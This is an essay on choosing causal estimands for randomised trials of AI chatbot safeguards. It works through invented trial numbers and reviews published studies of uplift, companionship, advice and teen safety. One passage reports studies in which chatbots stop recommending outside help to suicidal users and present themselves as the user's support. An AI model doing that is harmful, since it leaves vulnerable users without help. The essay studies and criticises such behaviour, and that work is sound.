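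The right effect depends on who will use it. A crisis service planning its staffing needs the total effect, because it will have to handle the four extra crises per 1,000 users. Young and colleagues recommend reporting the effect on the competing event, here death, alongside the total effect. Few people would call this measure harmful once they knew that deaths had fallen from 200 to 100. A clinic that already gives its patients medical checks would want to know that adding counselling prevents 16 crises per 1,000. It is hard to think of anyone who could act on the 2.0 points, because nobody can prevent all deaths.

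In medicine, the usual worry is the opposite: a treatment can look protective because it kills people in other ways, as with the prostate cancer treatments discussed earlier. Stensrud and colleagues checked for this in the trial of high-dose estrogen. The estimated three-year risk of dying from prostate cancer was 21% on placebo and 14% on estrogen. For a hypothetical drug with estrogen's effect on the cancer but not on other deaths, it was 15%, so most of the reduction seemed to come from estrogen's effect on the cancer.

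### What each effect assumes

Randomisation and complete follow-up are enough to estimate the total effect. Estimating the other two also requires the analyst to have measured whatever makes people more likely both to die and to have a crisis, which in the invented trial is frailty. The calculation for the controlled direct effect is the same as for the hypothetical strategy, with frailty as X and survival in place of staying.

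For the separable direct effect, let c be the arm whose counselling people get and m the arm whose medical care they get. The risk is then

Σₓ P(X = x) × P(survived | A = m, X = x) × P(crisis | A = c, survived, X = x)

With counselling but no medical check, this is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.04, or 6.8%, which matches the 68 crises in the table.

An analyst who had not recorded frailty would wrongly estimate the controlled direct effect as a fall of 0.7 points instead of 2.0, and the separable direct effect without a medical check as a fall of 0.5 instead of 1.2. The second error is smaller partly because one of the two risks, the control arm's 8%, comes directly from the trial and needs no adjustment. Kawahara, McGrath and Young (2025), in *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics*, found the same pattern in various simulated settings, though they caution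 that it may not be general. They also found that the two effects could have opposite signs when competing events were common, but hardly differed when these events were rare.

The controlled direct effect also requires positivity, which here means that some people at every level of frailty survive in both arms. If every frail user in the control arm died, an analyst could still estimate the separable direct effect without a medical check, because those people would die with or without counselling and add no crises to either side. When only a few frail users survive, their large weights make the estimate of the controlled direct effect imprecise. In simulations by Kawahara and colleagues, its variance was up to 100 times that of the estimated separable direct effect.

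The separable direct effect requires that, among people who are equally frail and still alive and unharmed, the medical check does not change the risk of a crisis and counselling does not change the risk of death. Stensrud and colleagues call these the dismissible component conditions. They would fail if the check also relieved pain and so made people less desperate. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) extends the definition to cases where a component affects shared causes of both events. The effects are harder to separate when a treatment acts on both events through one mechanism. Statins may reduce both deaths and dementia by lowering cholesterol, and to separate the two effects Stensrud and colleagues had to imagine a surgical implant that diverts cholesterol around the small vessels of the brain.

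They also point out that a four-arm trial, with one arm for each combination of components, could test the conditions and confirm the estimates. No trial could do that for the controlled direct effect, or for the effect among people who would survive in either arm. For most drugs, the four-arm trial can't be run because nobody can make the components separately. A chatbot developer could run it by controlling the counselling offer and the medical check with separate settings.

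## What published AI trials have estimated

Researchers who run AI trials already must decide how to handle people who drop out, ignore their instructions or use a model they were not given. At least one team has made those decisions using the terms of E9(R1).

### A biology trial with named estimands

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work of the kind needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Both groups worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The main outcome was completing three of the tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless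 virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three.

The planners had expected success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%. With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the arms is 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could not rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

The analysis plan lists dropping out, withdrawing and breaking the protocol as intercurrent events. It uses the treatment policy strategy for the main outcome and the hypothetical strategy for an exploratory outcome, the time people took to succeed. The team registered the plan after the trial started but before the analysts knew who was in which arm. Hong had earlier urged AI researchers to adopt E9, in the forum essay cited in the opening section. The trial measured what AI enables people to do, not whether a safeguard reduces harm to users, so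 it is a precedent for only part of what a safety trial would need.

Twenty-five people left early or missed more than four sessions, 13 in the AI arm and 12 in the internet arm. We can use the published counts for growing cells to compare three ways of handling these participants.

| How the analysis treats the 25 people | AI arm | Internet arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts their successes (treatment policy) | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) | +13.6 points |
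| Counts them all as failures (composite) | 51 of 77 (66.2%) | 40 of 76 (52.6%) | +13.6 points |
| Leaves them out (per protocol) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | +17.2 points |

Leaving out the 25 lowers the P value from 0.059 to 0.025, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. Hong and colleagues use the per-protocol figures only as supporting evidence, to estimate the effect under ideal attendance. That effect is hypothetical, and dropping the 25 estimates it correctly only if they would have done as well as everyone else had they attended. This seems doubtful because only 4 of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 91 of the other 128, though some of that gap is because they spent less time trying.

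The first two rows agree because almost equal numbers left each arm and few of those who left had succeeded. Anyone who left also lost access to the laboratory and so could not succeed later. The treatment policy and while-on-treatment strategies therefore give the same answer here, but they would not in a chatbot trial.

The AI arm succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average (P = 0.02). For this estimate, the analysts stopped following people when they left, which amounts to assuming that leavers would have succeeded at the same rate as those still working. If the leavers were mostly struggling, this makes both arms look faster than they would have been if everyone had stayed. It is hard to say how much this affects the gap between the arms.

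### Control users who reach AI anyway

Participants in the biology trial's internet arm used laptops that blocked AI tools, but 4 of the 76 said in an exit survey that they had occasionally used AI. Excluding these four did not change any conclusion.

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 practitioners who had run such studies, and several worried that control participants would use AI anyway. One pointed out that control patients in a drug trial probably cannot get the drug, whereas almost anybody can open a chatbot. Paying participants for good performance makes cheating more tempting. Some practitioners monitor the control group and remove people who break the rules. Others suggested an "amnesty" at the end of the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data.

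Excluding users who break the trial's rules can replace one error with another. Suppose 700 control users in the distress-feature trial install a browser add-on that works just like the feature. All of them would stay in either arm, so the add-on cuts their risk of a crisis from 2% to 1%, and the control arm has 263 crises instead of 270.

| Analysis | Control arm | Measure arm | Effect of the feature |
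|---|---|---|---|
| No one uses the add-on | 270 of 10,000 | 240 of 10,000 | −0.30 points |
| Keep the 700 add-on users | 263 of 10,000 | 240 of 10,000 | −0.23 points |
| Remove the 700 add-on users | 256 of 9,300 | 240 of 10,000 | −0.35 points |

Keeping the 700 gives a correct treatment policy estimate, but only for a world where people can get the feature elsewhere. Removing them overstates the benefit, because they were at lower risk than the average control user and the measure arm still includes 700 people like them.

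A developer that wants to estimate the effect without the add-on should use the hypothetical strategy. It would stop counting the 700 users who installed the add-on and give more weight to the 6,300 similar control users who did not, which brings the estimate back to 0.30 points. An amnesty is useful because the analyst needs to know who installed the add-on. The developer should still publish the estimate that includes everybody.

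The practitioners also suggested adjusting for non-compliance after the trial. Under E9(R1), such an adjustment usually estimates a different effect, so it can't correct the original estimate.

Blocking access to other models also affects the estimand. People in the biology trial's AI arm could use only three companies' models, with the safety classifiers switched off. Adding a third arm with the classifiers on would have made it a trial of a safeguard. However, participants whose requests the classifiers refused could not have gone to any other company's model, so the trial would have measured the safeguard's effect when nobody can get around it, which is a large assumption for a question about misuse.

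### Updates in the middle of a trial

The AI arm gained access to two new models during the biology trial, GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. This did not breach the protocol, because the treatment was access to whatever leading models the three companies offered. The estimate therefore applies to the mix of models available that summer, not any one of them.

In other trials, investigators can't control whether the model changes. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing far more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Paskov and colleagues distinguish between updates that reach all participants at once and updates that reach some before others. In the first case, the arms stay comparable, but the trial estimates the effect of exposure to a changing system. In the second, people in the same arm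 receive different treatments at the same time, so "the measure" no longer refers to a single treatment.

Even an update that reaches both arms at once can reverse a result. Suppose the developer of the distress feature updates its model after six weeks, which makes the plain chatbot as safe as the chatbot with the feature but gives no further benefit to people who have the feature. People who left do not come back, and crises otherwise occur at a constant rate.

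| Period | Crises: control | Crises: measure | Effect of the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–6 | 135 | 120 | −0.15 points |
| Weeks 7–12 | 80 | 120 | +0.40 points |
| All 12 weeks | 215 | 240 | +0.25 points |

After the update, the feature no longer prevents any crises, but the 2,000 people it drove away are still using a more dangerous model. A developer that saw only the last row might conclude that the feature had never worked. Reporting the periods separately would show that it worked before the update. Randomisation supports both comparisons.

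Updates can sharply change how a chatbot handles distress. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested how long chatbots keep recommending outside help to a user who refuses it. In all five product lines where they could compare two consecutive versions, the newer version stopped sooner. In two OpenAI lines, the average number of refusals before the chatbot stopped fell by about half. A trial that was running when one of those versions was released would have tested two noticeably different products.

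The practitioners wanted developers to guarantee researchers a fixed version for the length of a study. This would give a cleaner estimand, but the version might be out of use by the time the results appeared.

### Heavier users and people who follow advice

A randomised trial can attract most attention for a comparison that was not randomised. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants were randomly assigned to use text or one of two voices, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The outcomes were loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The assigned conditions made no significant difference, according to a later revision of the abstract, but people who chose to use the chatbot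 more had worse outcomes.

Nobody assigned the amount of use, so loneliness could be a cause of heavy use or a result of it, as with the reports in the previous section. Adjusting for loneliness at enrolment would help, but it would not account for someone who became lonelier and used the AI more after a relationship ended in week two. The finding is a reason to run a trial that assigns different limits on use, but it does not show what such limits would achieve.

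The March 2025 version of the paper reported significant effects of the assigned conditions, in regressions that adjusted for daily use. This adjustment can make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose half the people in each arm are lonely and nothing in the trial changes this. Only the lonely people in the text arm use the chatbot heavily, but everyone in the voice arm does because the voice is so engaging. All the heavy users in the text arm are then lonely, compared with half of those in the voice arm. An analyst who compared people with equal use would wrongly conclude that the voice halves loneliness.

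The adjusted analysis also estimates a different effect, the one the voice would have if people used it exactly as much as text. The unadjusted analysis includes any effect the voice has by changing how much people use the chatbot, so it is usually the relevant one for a company choosing a default voice.

Dropout and exclusions also make the results harder to interpret. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the trial, and the researchers excluded people who did not keep to their assigned mode, so the comparison includes only people who finished and complied. At best, it estimates the effect in a principal stratum, the people who would have finished and complied in any of the nine conditions. Even that requires the same kinds of people to have finished and complied in each condition. A treatment policy estimate would have needed final questionnaires from the people who dropped out.

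A trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute had far fewer dropouts, but it required much less of participants. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 UK adults who each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Participants in eight of the nine conditions discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and those in the ninth talked about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. The advice groups felt slightly worse than the hobby group immediately after the conversation, but the groups did not differ at follow-up.

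These are close to treatment policy estimates, because the analysis kept people in their assigned groups whether or not they followed the advice. The researchers removed only seven people, who seemed to have used another AI to write their side of the conversation.

At follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and their well-being had improved more than that of people who had not. The same was true in the hobby group, where 59.5% had followed some advice and the gap was, if anything, wider. Hobby tips seem unlikely to improve well-being as much as advice about a serious personal problem. A more likely explanation, which Luettgau and colleagues also warn about, is that people who were ready to make changes both followed advice and felt better. Without the hobby group, the benefit of personal advice would have looked much more convincing.

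### Safeguards that both arms received

Of these studies, the same trial comes closest to a randomised test of a safeguard that also measured harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants in the eight advice conditions to GPT-4o with either a safety-oriented prompt or a minimal one, then used short questionnaires to check whether their depression or anxiety had worsened. About 6–8% in each condition got meaningfully worse, with no sign that the safety prompt made a difference.

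However, every participant also had the protection of an output filter. A second model checked each reply, and if it judged a reply harmful, GPT-4o had to write another. Let M equal 1 if a user receives harmful advice and 0 if not. Apart from the filter's mistakes, M was 0 for everybody, so the trial estimated

E[Y(1, M = 0)] − E[Y(0, M = 0)]

This is a controlled direct effect, like the one in the previous section with death prevented. It excludes the most obvious way a safety prompt could help, which is by stopping the model from giving harmful advice.

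The filter left little out of the trial's results. Without it, only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received a potentially harmful reply, and the safety prompt did not clearly change how often the model wrote one. The trial's size is probably the bigger limitation. With roughly 1,000 people per type of prompt and about 7% getting worse, the sample-size formula used earlier implies that the trial could reliably detect only differences of about three percentage points or more. Even if harmful advice had made all 22 people worse, the trial would probably not have detected the effect.

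The participants were also members of the general public having a single conversation, rather than people in crisis who talk to a chatbot every night. Luettgau and colleagues chose this design partly for ethical reasons. Very few participants would have had an emergency in the following fortnight.

In a smaller trial, reported in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Campellone, Flom and colleagues randomly assigned 160 adults to two versions of Woebot, a mental health support app, for two weeks. A language model wrote parts of the conversation for 81 people, and fixed rules produced all of it for the other 79. There were no serious adverse events. Reviewers read all 2,207 generated replies and found none that broke the rules against giving medical advice, diagnosing, using offensive language or answering off-topic questions.

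This trial randomized participants to generated or rule-based text, not to different levels of protection. Everyone in the generative arm had the same guardrails, and both arms had the classifier that checked for signs that a user might harm themselves or others and offered helplines. The trial therefore does not estimate the effect of any guardrail. Campellone and colleagues propose a later study that would measure each guardrail layer's contribution separately.

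The absence of serious events is weak evidence too. At the control arm's risk in the distress-feature example, 81 people would have about 0.4 crises in two weeks, so most trials of this size would have none, with or without guardrails. This trial also excluded people with a recent suicide attempt or a current plan. The team, all employees of the company that makes Woebot, say the trial was too small to compare the arms statistically.

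The count of 2,207 replies is more informative. When no failures occur, the upper 95% limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 0.14% here. The true limit is somewhat higher because the replies came from only 81 people and were not independent. Luettgau and colleagues judged 0.09% of GPT-4o's replies potentially harmful before filtering. At that rate, 2,207 replies would include only about two. The two teams defined failure differently, but finding no failures in a few thousand replies doesn't prove that guardrails improve on an ordinary model.

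Counting events only during use suits rule-breaking replies but not crises (see the while-on-treatment section). The Woebot team monitored conversations in the app and asked about adverse events in its questionnaires, but did not follow anyone beyond the two weeks.

### Simulated users who never leave

Tests on simulated users can be far larger than trials and can include situations too dangerous to test on people. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model playing a teenager. Clinicians wrote the 106 basic scenarios, which branched into 983 variants. The researchers compared replies with and without a "teen-aware" system prompt, which told the chatbot the user's age and asked it to focus on safety and avoid encouraging emotional dependence. Another language model graded the replies on 22 criteria. The failure rate was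 43.3% without the prompt and 24.9% with it.

Simulation removes the basic difficulty of causal inference, which is that nobody can observe the same person in both arms. Mock and colleagues could run the same scenario with and without the prompt. They could also copy a conversation partway through and have the teenager accept help in one copy and decline it in the other. They observed both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness in the models' replies.

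But the outcome is the chatbot's behaviour, and no one can come to harm. The simulated teenager may argue or refuse help but always carries on, up to 20 exchanges, so the 18.4-point improvement is a hypothetical estimate of what would happen if nobody left. A prompt that makes a chatbot less of a companion could well drive away teenagers who came for company. If 20% of them moved to an app that failed 60% of the criteria, the average failure rate would be 31.9%, still well below 43.3%. The prompt would stop reducing the average only if more than half of them moved there. However, this calculation treats every failure as equally bad for every teenager, and those who left might be the ones at most risk.

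The results also varied widely between the criteria included in the average. Failures that encouraged emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%, and failures to respond to self-harm stayed near 75%. These last two rates cover only the conversations in which the topics came up. If the prompt changed which conversations reached those topics, the two groups of conversations would not be comparable. The same problem arises when a trial compares only the users who stay in each arm. A simulation can avoid it by scoring every matched pair of conversations, including pairs in which the topic came up in only one of the two.

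Nepal and colleagues examined the case where a user turns down help but keeps talking instead of leaving. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, the user disclosed suicidal thoughts, refused every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject to medieval history. All the chatbots recommended help at first, 99.7% of the time in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 then kept recommending it through an average of only 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The chatbots that stopped recommending help soonest more often presented themselves as the user's source of support.

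For the distress feature, what the chatbot does after a user refuses help is therefore part of the treatment, and the protocol has to describe it. It could also affect who leaves. A real user might accept help at the third suggestion or close the app, but a scripted user can't do either. Neither extreme of persistence is obviously safer, and Nepal and colleagues say the right amount is unknown.

The result of any such trial would depend strongly on the estimand. Suppose a very persistent chatbot persuades some users to call a helpline but irritates many others into leaving. A composite of "harmed or left" would make it look much worse, while on-platform counts would make it look better. Only a treatment policy estimate would show whether users as a whole had fewer crises. The trial could also test a third option, asking reluctant users what is stopping them, which the chatbots did in only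 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged such users to seek help.

### Randomising a safeguard in ordinary use

None of these studies randomly assigned a safeguard to a chatbot's ordinary users and then counted harm among them, including those who left.

Most of the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners were also much too small to detect rare harms. The median study had 110 participants and only three had more than 1,000, while the distress-feature trial would need 43,000 per arm. Recruiting that many people to a laboratory isn't feasible, but a large chatbot company already has enough users.

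One of the practitioners suggested using staged releases as trials. Companies often release a new feature to some users before others, because they cannot or don't want to give it to everybody at once. If a company randomly chooses who gets a safeguard first, the release is a randomised trial at little extra cost. If it instead starts with one country or with paying customers, the groups may differ in other ways, and the comparison needs further assumptions.

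A staggered release would not make it easier to trace people who leave. It would also have to be slow, because the remaining users stop being a control group once they get the feature. A release that reaches everyone within two weeks can't measure a twelve-week risk.

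## What a developer may claim

A company that randomises the release of the distress feature and follows everyone for twelve weeks can get five different results from the same records. The table shows them with 95% confidence intervals for 10,000 users per arm.

| Strategy | Outcome compared | With the feature | Without it | Effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Any crisis | 2.4% | 2.7% | −0.3 | −0.7 to +0.1 |
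| Hypothetical | Any crisis, had nobody left | 1.3% | 2.6% | −1.3 | −1.8 to −0.8 |
| Composite | Crisis or leaving | 30.7% | 12.2% | +18.5 | +17.4 to +19.6 |
| While on treatment | Crisis before leaving | 0.7% | 2.2% | −1.5 | −1.8 to −1.2 |
| Principal stratum | Any crisis, among people who would stay in either arm | 1.0% | 2.0% | −1.0 | −1.8 to +0.2 |

The interval for the hypothetical strategy comes from the version of the trial in which 600 high-risk users keep the feature. The last interval is wide because, even under three assumptions, the trial data only narrow the effect in the stratum to between −1.4 and −0.4 points, and sampling error widens that range further.

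The three estimates whose intervals exclude zero are the three that use no data on what happened to people after they left. A developer that wants a firm result therefore has a reason to prefer them, but it could instead run a bigger trial. With 43,000 users per arm, the treatment policy interval would typically run from −0.5 to −0.1.

### Five claims and five overreaches

Kelly and colleagues offer a standard sentence for testing claims about AI trials. It has blanks for the population, the assigned condition, the estimated change with its confidence interval, the outcome, the comparison, the study period and the limits of generalisation. They suggest that a claim that cannot be put in this form is probably an overreach.

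The test is useful, but the most misleading of the five results would pass it. A developer could fill in the blanks with "Among our users, assignment to the feature caused an estimated change of −1.5 points in crises on our platform, compared with the plain chatbot, over twelve weeks" without mentioning that 3,000 people left. A safety trial needs one more blank, for how the analysis treated people who left. This is consistent with the guidelines' instruction elsewhere not to write that AI "causes improvement" without specifying the estimand.

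Each supported claim in the table completes this sentence: "Among adults who used our chatbot in spring 2026 and agreed to follow-up, assignment to the distress feature instead of the plain chatbot ..." Each claim covers twelve weeks, and "crisis" means a crisis that needed emergency care. Each should end by saying that claims about other users, models or periods would need further evidence.

| Strategy | Supported claim | Overreach |
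|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | "... changed the risk of a crisis by −0.3 points (−0.7 to +0.1), counting crises after people left." | "The feature prevents one crisis in nine." |
| Hypothetical | "... would have lowered the risk of a crisis by 1.3 points (0.8 to 1.8) if nobody had left either version, assuming that high-risk users who left would have fared like those who stayed." | "Turning the feature on for everyone will halve the number of crises." |
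| Composite | "... raised the share of people who had a crisis or left by 18.5 points (17.4 to 19.6), entirely because more people left." | "The feature harms almost one user in five." |
| While on treatment | "... lowered the share of people who had a crisis before leaving by 1.5 points (1.2 to 1.8). We did not count later crises, and 30% left with the feature, against 10% without it." | "Our users are now two thirds less likely to have a crisis." |
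| Principal stratum | "... changed the risk of a crisis by between −1.8 and +0.2 points among people who would have stayed with either version, under three assumptions that we list." | "Keep the feature on and it will halve your risk." |

The first overreach doesn't account for chance. Claiming "The feature makes no difference" would be just as wrong, because the interval also includes a fall of more than a quarter in the number of crises. The other four start from a correct number and apply it to something it doesn't measure. For example, the composite claim is about people who had a crisis or left, so it is wrong to describe all of them as harmed.

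A developer should report how many users left each arm, as a rate, alongside whichever estimate it leads with. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to watch for different dropout rates between arms as a possible sign of harm. Under the FDA edition of E9(R1), trial reports should summarise the number and timing of each intercurrent event in each arm.

### Hypothetical or composite, case by case

When different reasons for leaving call for different strategies, the hypothetical and composite strategies are the hardest to choose between. The hypothetical strategy replaces what happened after the event with an estimate, while the composite strategy records a bad outcome instead. For the composite strategy, the FDA edition states that any score assigned for failure should meaningfully reflect the lack of benefit to the patient.

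The table sets out what three people might want to know about each of four events.

| Event | A user | An engineer | A regulator | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User switches the feature off out of irritation | Will I be safer if I turn it on, given that I may turn it off again? | How many crises would a less annoying version prevent? | Has turning it on by default made users safer? | Hypothetical, for the engineer only |
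| User leaves over the price | Does it help people who keep paying? | Does it work, whatever we charge? | What happens to people who stop paying? | Hypothetical, for the user and the engineer |
| Company suspends the account after an incident | What happens to me if I am cut off? | Does it prevent the incidents that lead to suspension? | How many people came to serious harm, including those the company removed? | Composite, for the engineer and the regulator |
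| User dies in an accident | Does it lower my risk of a crisis? | Does it lower the risk of a crisis? | Does it, and did more people die in one arm? | Hypothetical, with deaths reported separately |

A composite strategy works worst when users leave because the feature irritates them. It would count all 2,000 users whom the feature drives away as failures, although 1,880 of them have no crisis. The hypothetical strategy at least answers the engineer's question, provided the scenario is a feature that drives nobody away. Neither strategy answers the regulator's question, which requires the treatment policy estimate, or the user's, because a user's change in risk depends on how likely that person is to keep the feature.

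A composite distorts the result less when people leave over the price. Suppose the analyst counts those 1,000 users in each arm as failures and everyone else's crises as they happened. The totals are 1,190 in the measure arm and 1,220 in the control arm. The difference is still 0.3 points, because both arms gain the same number of failures, but the relative reduction shrinks from 11% to 2.5%, and the added failures don't represent harm to anyone. The hypothetical strategy gives the engineer a usable estimate, the fall of 0.5 points calculated earlier for a trial in which nobody leaves over the price. Answering the regulator's question again requires following the people who left.

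This changes if the feature caused the price rise. A company might charge more to pay for human help. Users who left over the price would then have left because of the feature, and an estimate that assumes they stayed would leave out part of its effect.

For suspension, a composite strategy is better than a hypothetical one. The choice matters for an outcome like the week-12 distress score, where scoring each suspended user at 100 gave averages of 31.4 with the feature and 32.1 without it. A hypothetical strategy would instead use the scores those users would have had if they had carried on chatting. The developer suspends everyone who has a crisis, so the trial has no data on comparable users who carried on. If the suspended users would have averaged 60, the overall averages would be 30.6 with the feature and 30.9 without it. If they would have averaged 80, the overall averages would be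 31.0 and 31.5. The trial can't show which guess is closer. The 100 is arbitrary too, but it is openly a judgement about how bad the outcome is, and readers who disagree can substitute their own figure. Neither strategy deals with what happens to suspended users afterwards.

Accidental death rules out the treatment policy strategy. An industry working group that asked ICH for clarifications in December 2025 said that how to handle such events comes up often, and that trial teams and regulators hold strong and often opposing views on it. The group also asked whether a protocol must always list death as an intercurrent event, even when hardly anyone is likely to die. For the distress feature, the choice between the hypothetical and composite strategies makes little practical difference, because a composite of "crisis or death" would give nearly the same 0.3-point fall as the hypothetical strategy,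 with some unrelated deaths added to both arms.

The larger risk is mistaking a suicide for an accident. Some overdoses and single-car crashes are suicides, which the feature is meant to prevent. A careful protocol would use a composite strategy that counts any death of uncertain intent as harm, and would use the hypothetical strategy only for deaths that were clearly accidental.

### Claiming that a weaker safeguard does no harm

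A developer may also want to loosen or remove a safeguard and claim that this does no harm. The usual method is a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether the new option is worse than the old one by less than a margin fixed in advance. The new option passes if the whole confidence interval stays within the margin. Kelly and colleagues want the abstract to say when a trial is of this type, so that readers know what "success" meant.

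Suppose the developer plans to remove the distress feature and sets a margin of 0.5 points. Under treatment policy, removal adds 0.3 points, which is inside the margin. With 10,000 users per arm, the interval would typically reach 0.7, so the trial would fail. With about 97,500 per arm, the trial would have an 80% chance of passing, and the interval would typically run from 0.16 to 0.44.

That second trial would show that removing the feature causes crises, and it would also count as demonstrating non-inferiority. The developer could say that removal adds fewer than 50 crises per 10,000 users over twelve weeks, but it would be false to say that removal does no harm. For a chatbot with ten million users, an increase of 0.3 percentage points is 30,000 crises.

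The average also conceals who bears the harm, because removal doubles the risk of the 7,000 users who would have kept the feature.

The margin needs as much scrutiny as the estimate. The FDA edition warns against using effects from earlier trials to set a margin without checking that they share an estimand. The developer could have arrived at 0.5 points by taking the hypothetical effect of 1.3 points and deciding that losing a little under 40% of it would be tolerable. But the treatment policy benefit of the feature is only 0.3 points, so the developer could lose all of it and stay within the margin. Applying the same rule to the treatment policy benefit would give a margin of about 0.12 points, and removal would fail.

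E9(R1) warns more generally that in non-inferiority trials, the two arms can start to look alike after people stop their assigned treatment or take something else, for reasons unrelated to how similar the treatments are. This makes it harder for a developer to show a benefit in an ordinary trial, but easier to show non-inferiority. Suppose a rival's promotion draws half of every type of user out of both arms on the first day. Those people face the same risks whichever arm they came from, so the measured harm of removal falls from 0.3 points to 0.15. The guideline suggests using an estimand that directly addresses the events that make the arms look alike.

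Morgan, White and colleagues (2025), in *Applying the Estimands Framework to Non-Inferiority Trials*, limit the warning to "trial-specific" events, which happen because of the trial or its circumstances and would not happen in routine use. People also stop and switch treatments in ordinary life, and they argue that such events don't by themselves make a non-inferiority result spurious. A drug may be non-inferior when patients can take rescue medication and inferior when they can't, and both findings can be true. Examples of trial-specific events include pandemic lockdowns, doctors who hesitate over a treatment because its value is still uncertain, doctors who don't know that a patient is in a trial, and cancer trials that let control patients switch to a new drug they could not get outside the trial.

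In a chatbot trial, the second accounts mentioned earlier would be specific to the trial. If 2,000 of the 7,000 people who would keep the feature opened a second account to get it back, the arm without the feature would have 250 crises instead of 270, and removing the feature would seem to add only 0.1 points.

Morgan and colleagues' advice depends on whether investigators can recognise these events:

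- If no trial-specific events are likely, one estimand is enough, chosen as in any other trial.
- If they are likely and the data identify them, the estimand should use a hypothetical strategy for those events and whatever strategy suits the question for the rest.
- If they are likely but the data can't identify them, the trial needs two estimands. One assumes that every event would have happened anyway, and the other uses a hypothetical strategy for any event that might be trial-specific. Ideally, the new option should pass on both.

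If the developer can link second accounts to their owners, those accounts belong to the middle case, and inverse probability weighting recovers the 0.3 points. If the developer suspected that the trial also caused many departures to rival models, but could not tell which, it would need both estimates. Removal adds 0.3 points under treatment policy and 1.3 points if nobody leaves. The developer could not claim non-inferiority, because 1.3 is far outside the margin. Requiring both results is demanding, because estimates of hypothetical effects are usually less precise, and Morgan and colleagues accept that the second estimand will be supplementary in some trials.

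They do not accept the older safeguard of adding a per-protocol analysis. Their evidence is TOPPS, a trial in patients with blood cancers that compared a new policy of giving platelets only after signs of bleeding with giving them routinely. The margin was a 15-point increase in the share of patients who bled. In the intention-to-treat analysis, the increase was 8.4 points, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 15.2, so the new policy narrowly failed. In the per-protocol analysis, the increase was 4.5 points, with an interval of −3.0 to 12.0, so it passed. The supposedly stricter analysis was more lenient, probably because it excluded a much higher proportion of the patients who bled under the new policy than of those who bled under the routine one. For the distress feature, the error would go the other way. Comparing only people who stayed would put the harm of removal at 1.4 points.

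The proposal guards well against artefacts of a trial, but it does not protect the 7,000 users whose risk doubles. People would also find the feature irritating and leave in ordinary use, so their departures are not specific to the trial and the difference remains 0.3 points. A better comparator would protect those users more. Suppose people who disliked the feature could turn it off with one tap and stayed on the plain chatbot. The arm with the feature would have 200 crises instead of 240, and removing it would add 0.7 points, which is outside the margin. Removal looks tolerable in the original trial partly because the developer is comparing it with a badly designed feature.

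### Registering the choice before the trial starts

Anyone who chooses among the five estimands after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. The useless version of the feature from the while-on-treatment section causes 40 extra crises per 10,000 users but cuts on-platform crises from 220 to 140. With 10,000 users per arm, the P value for that fall would be about 0.00002. Correcting for multiple tests would not remove this result, because such corrections guard against chance findings and the fall is real, even though it doesn't measure whether users are safer.

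A developer therefore has to publish its primary estimand before the trial starts, not just before the analysis, because a chatbot company's own incident dashboards show the on-platform counts from the first week. Under the FDA edition, the protocol should specify a primary estimand, its main estimator and a suitable sensitivity analysis. Kelly and colleagues add a dated public registration with its version history, a single primary outcome and a log of deviations kept as they occur. They allow a composite as the primary outcome if the researchers register and justify its weights. If researchers change the primary outcome after seeing data, they should report both versions.

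A developer should register its definitions as well as its strategy, because small details in them can change the result as much as the choice of strategy does. Under the mixed estimand, which applies a hypothetical strategy to users who leave over price and a treatment-policy strategy to those who leave out of irritation, the feature lowers risk by 0.5 points. If the developer later reclassified 1,000 of the irritated users as having left over price, the reduction would become 0.9 points. Many exit records would be vague enough to allow this. The registration should specify how staff will classify ambiguous departures, how long an absence must last to count as leaving, what score a suspended user gets and, for a non-inferiority trial, the margin.

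Plans sometimes have to change, for instance when a rival shuts down halfway through a trial. The FDA edition treats a change to the estimand as a threat to a trial's credibility and calls for a protocol amendment. It also calls for the final report to state whether each analysis was planned, introduced while the trial was blinded or added afterwards. A developer can still publish an unplanned analysis if it is labelled as unplanned, and a surprising one may be the report's most interesting result.

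People who read the results can still prefer a different estimand from the one registered. The industry working group told ICH that regulators had sometimes agreed a primary estimand with a company, then asked for a different one during the review and given it priority. This is frustrating for the company, but it is less worrying than a company changing its own estimand, because the regulator has no product to sell. Registration also does not correct a poor choice of estimand. A developer that registered on-platform crises as its primary outcome could still mislead readers, even if it followed its plan exactly.

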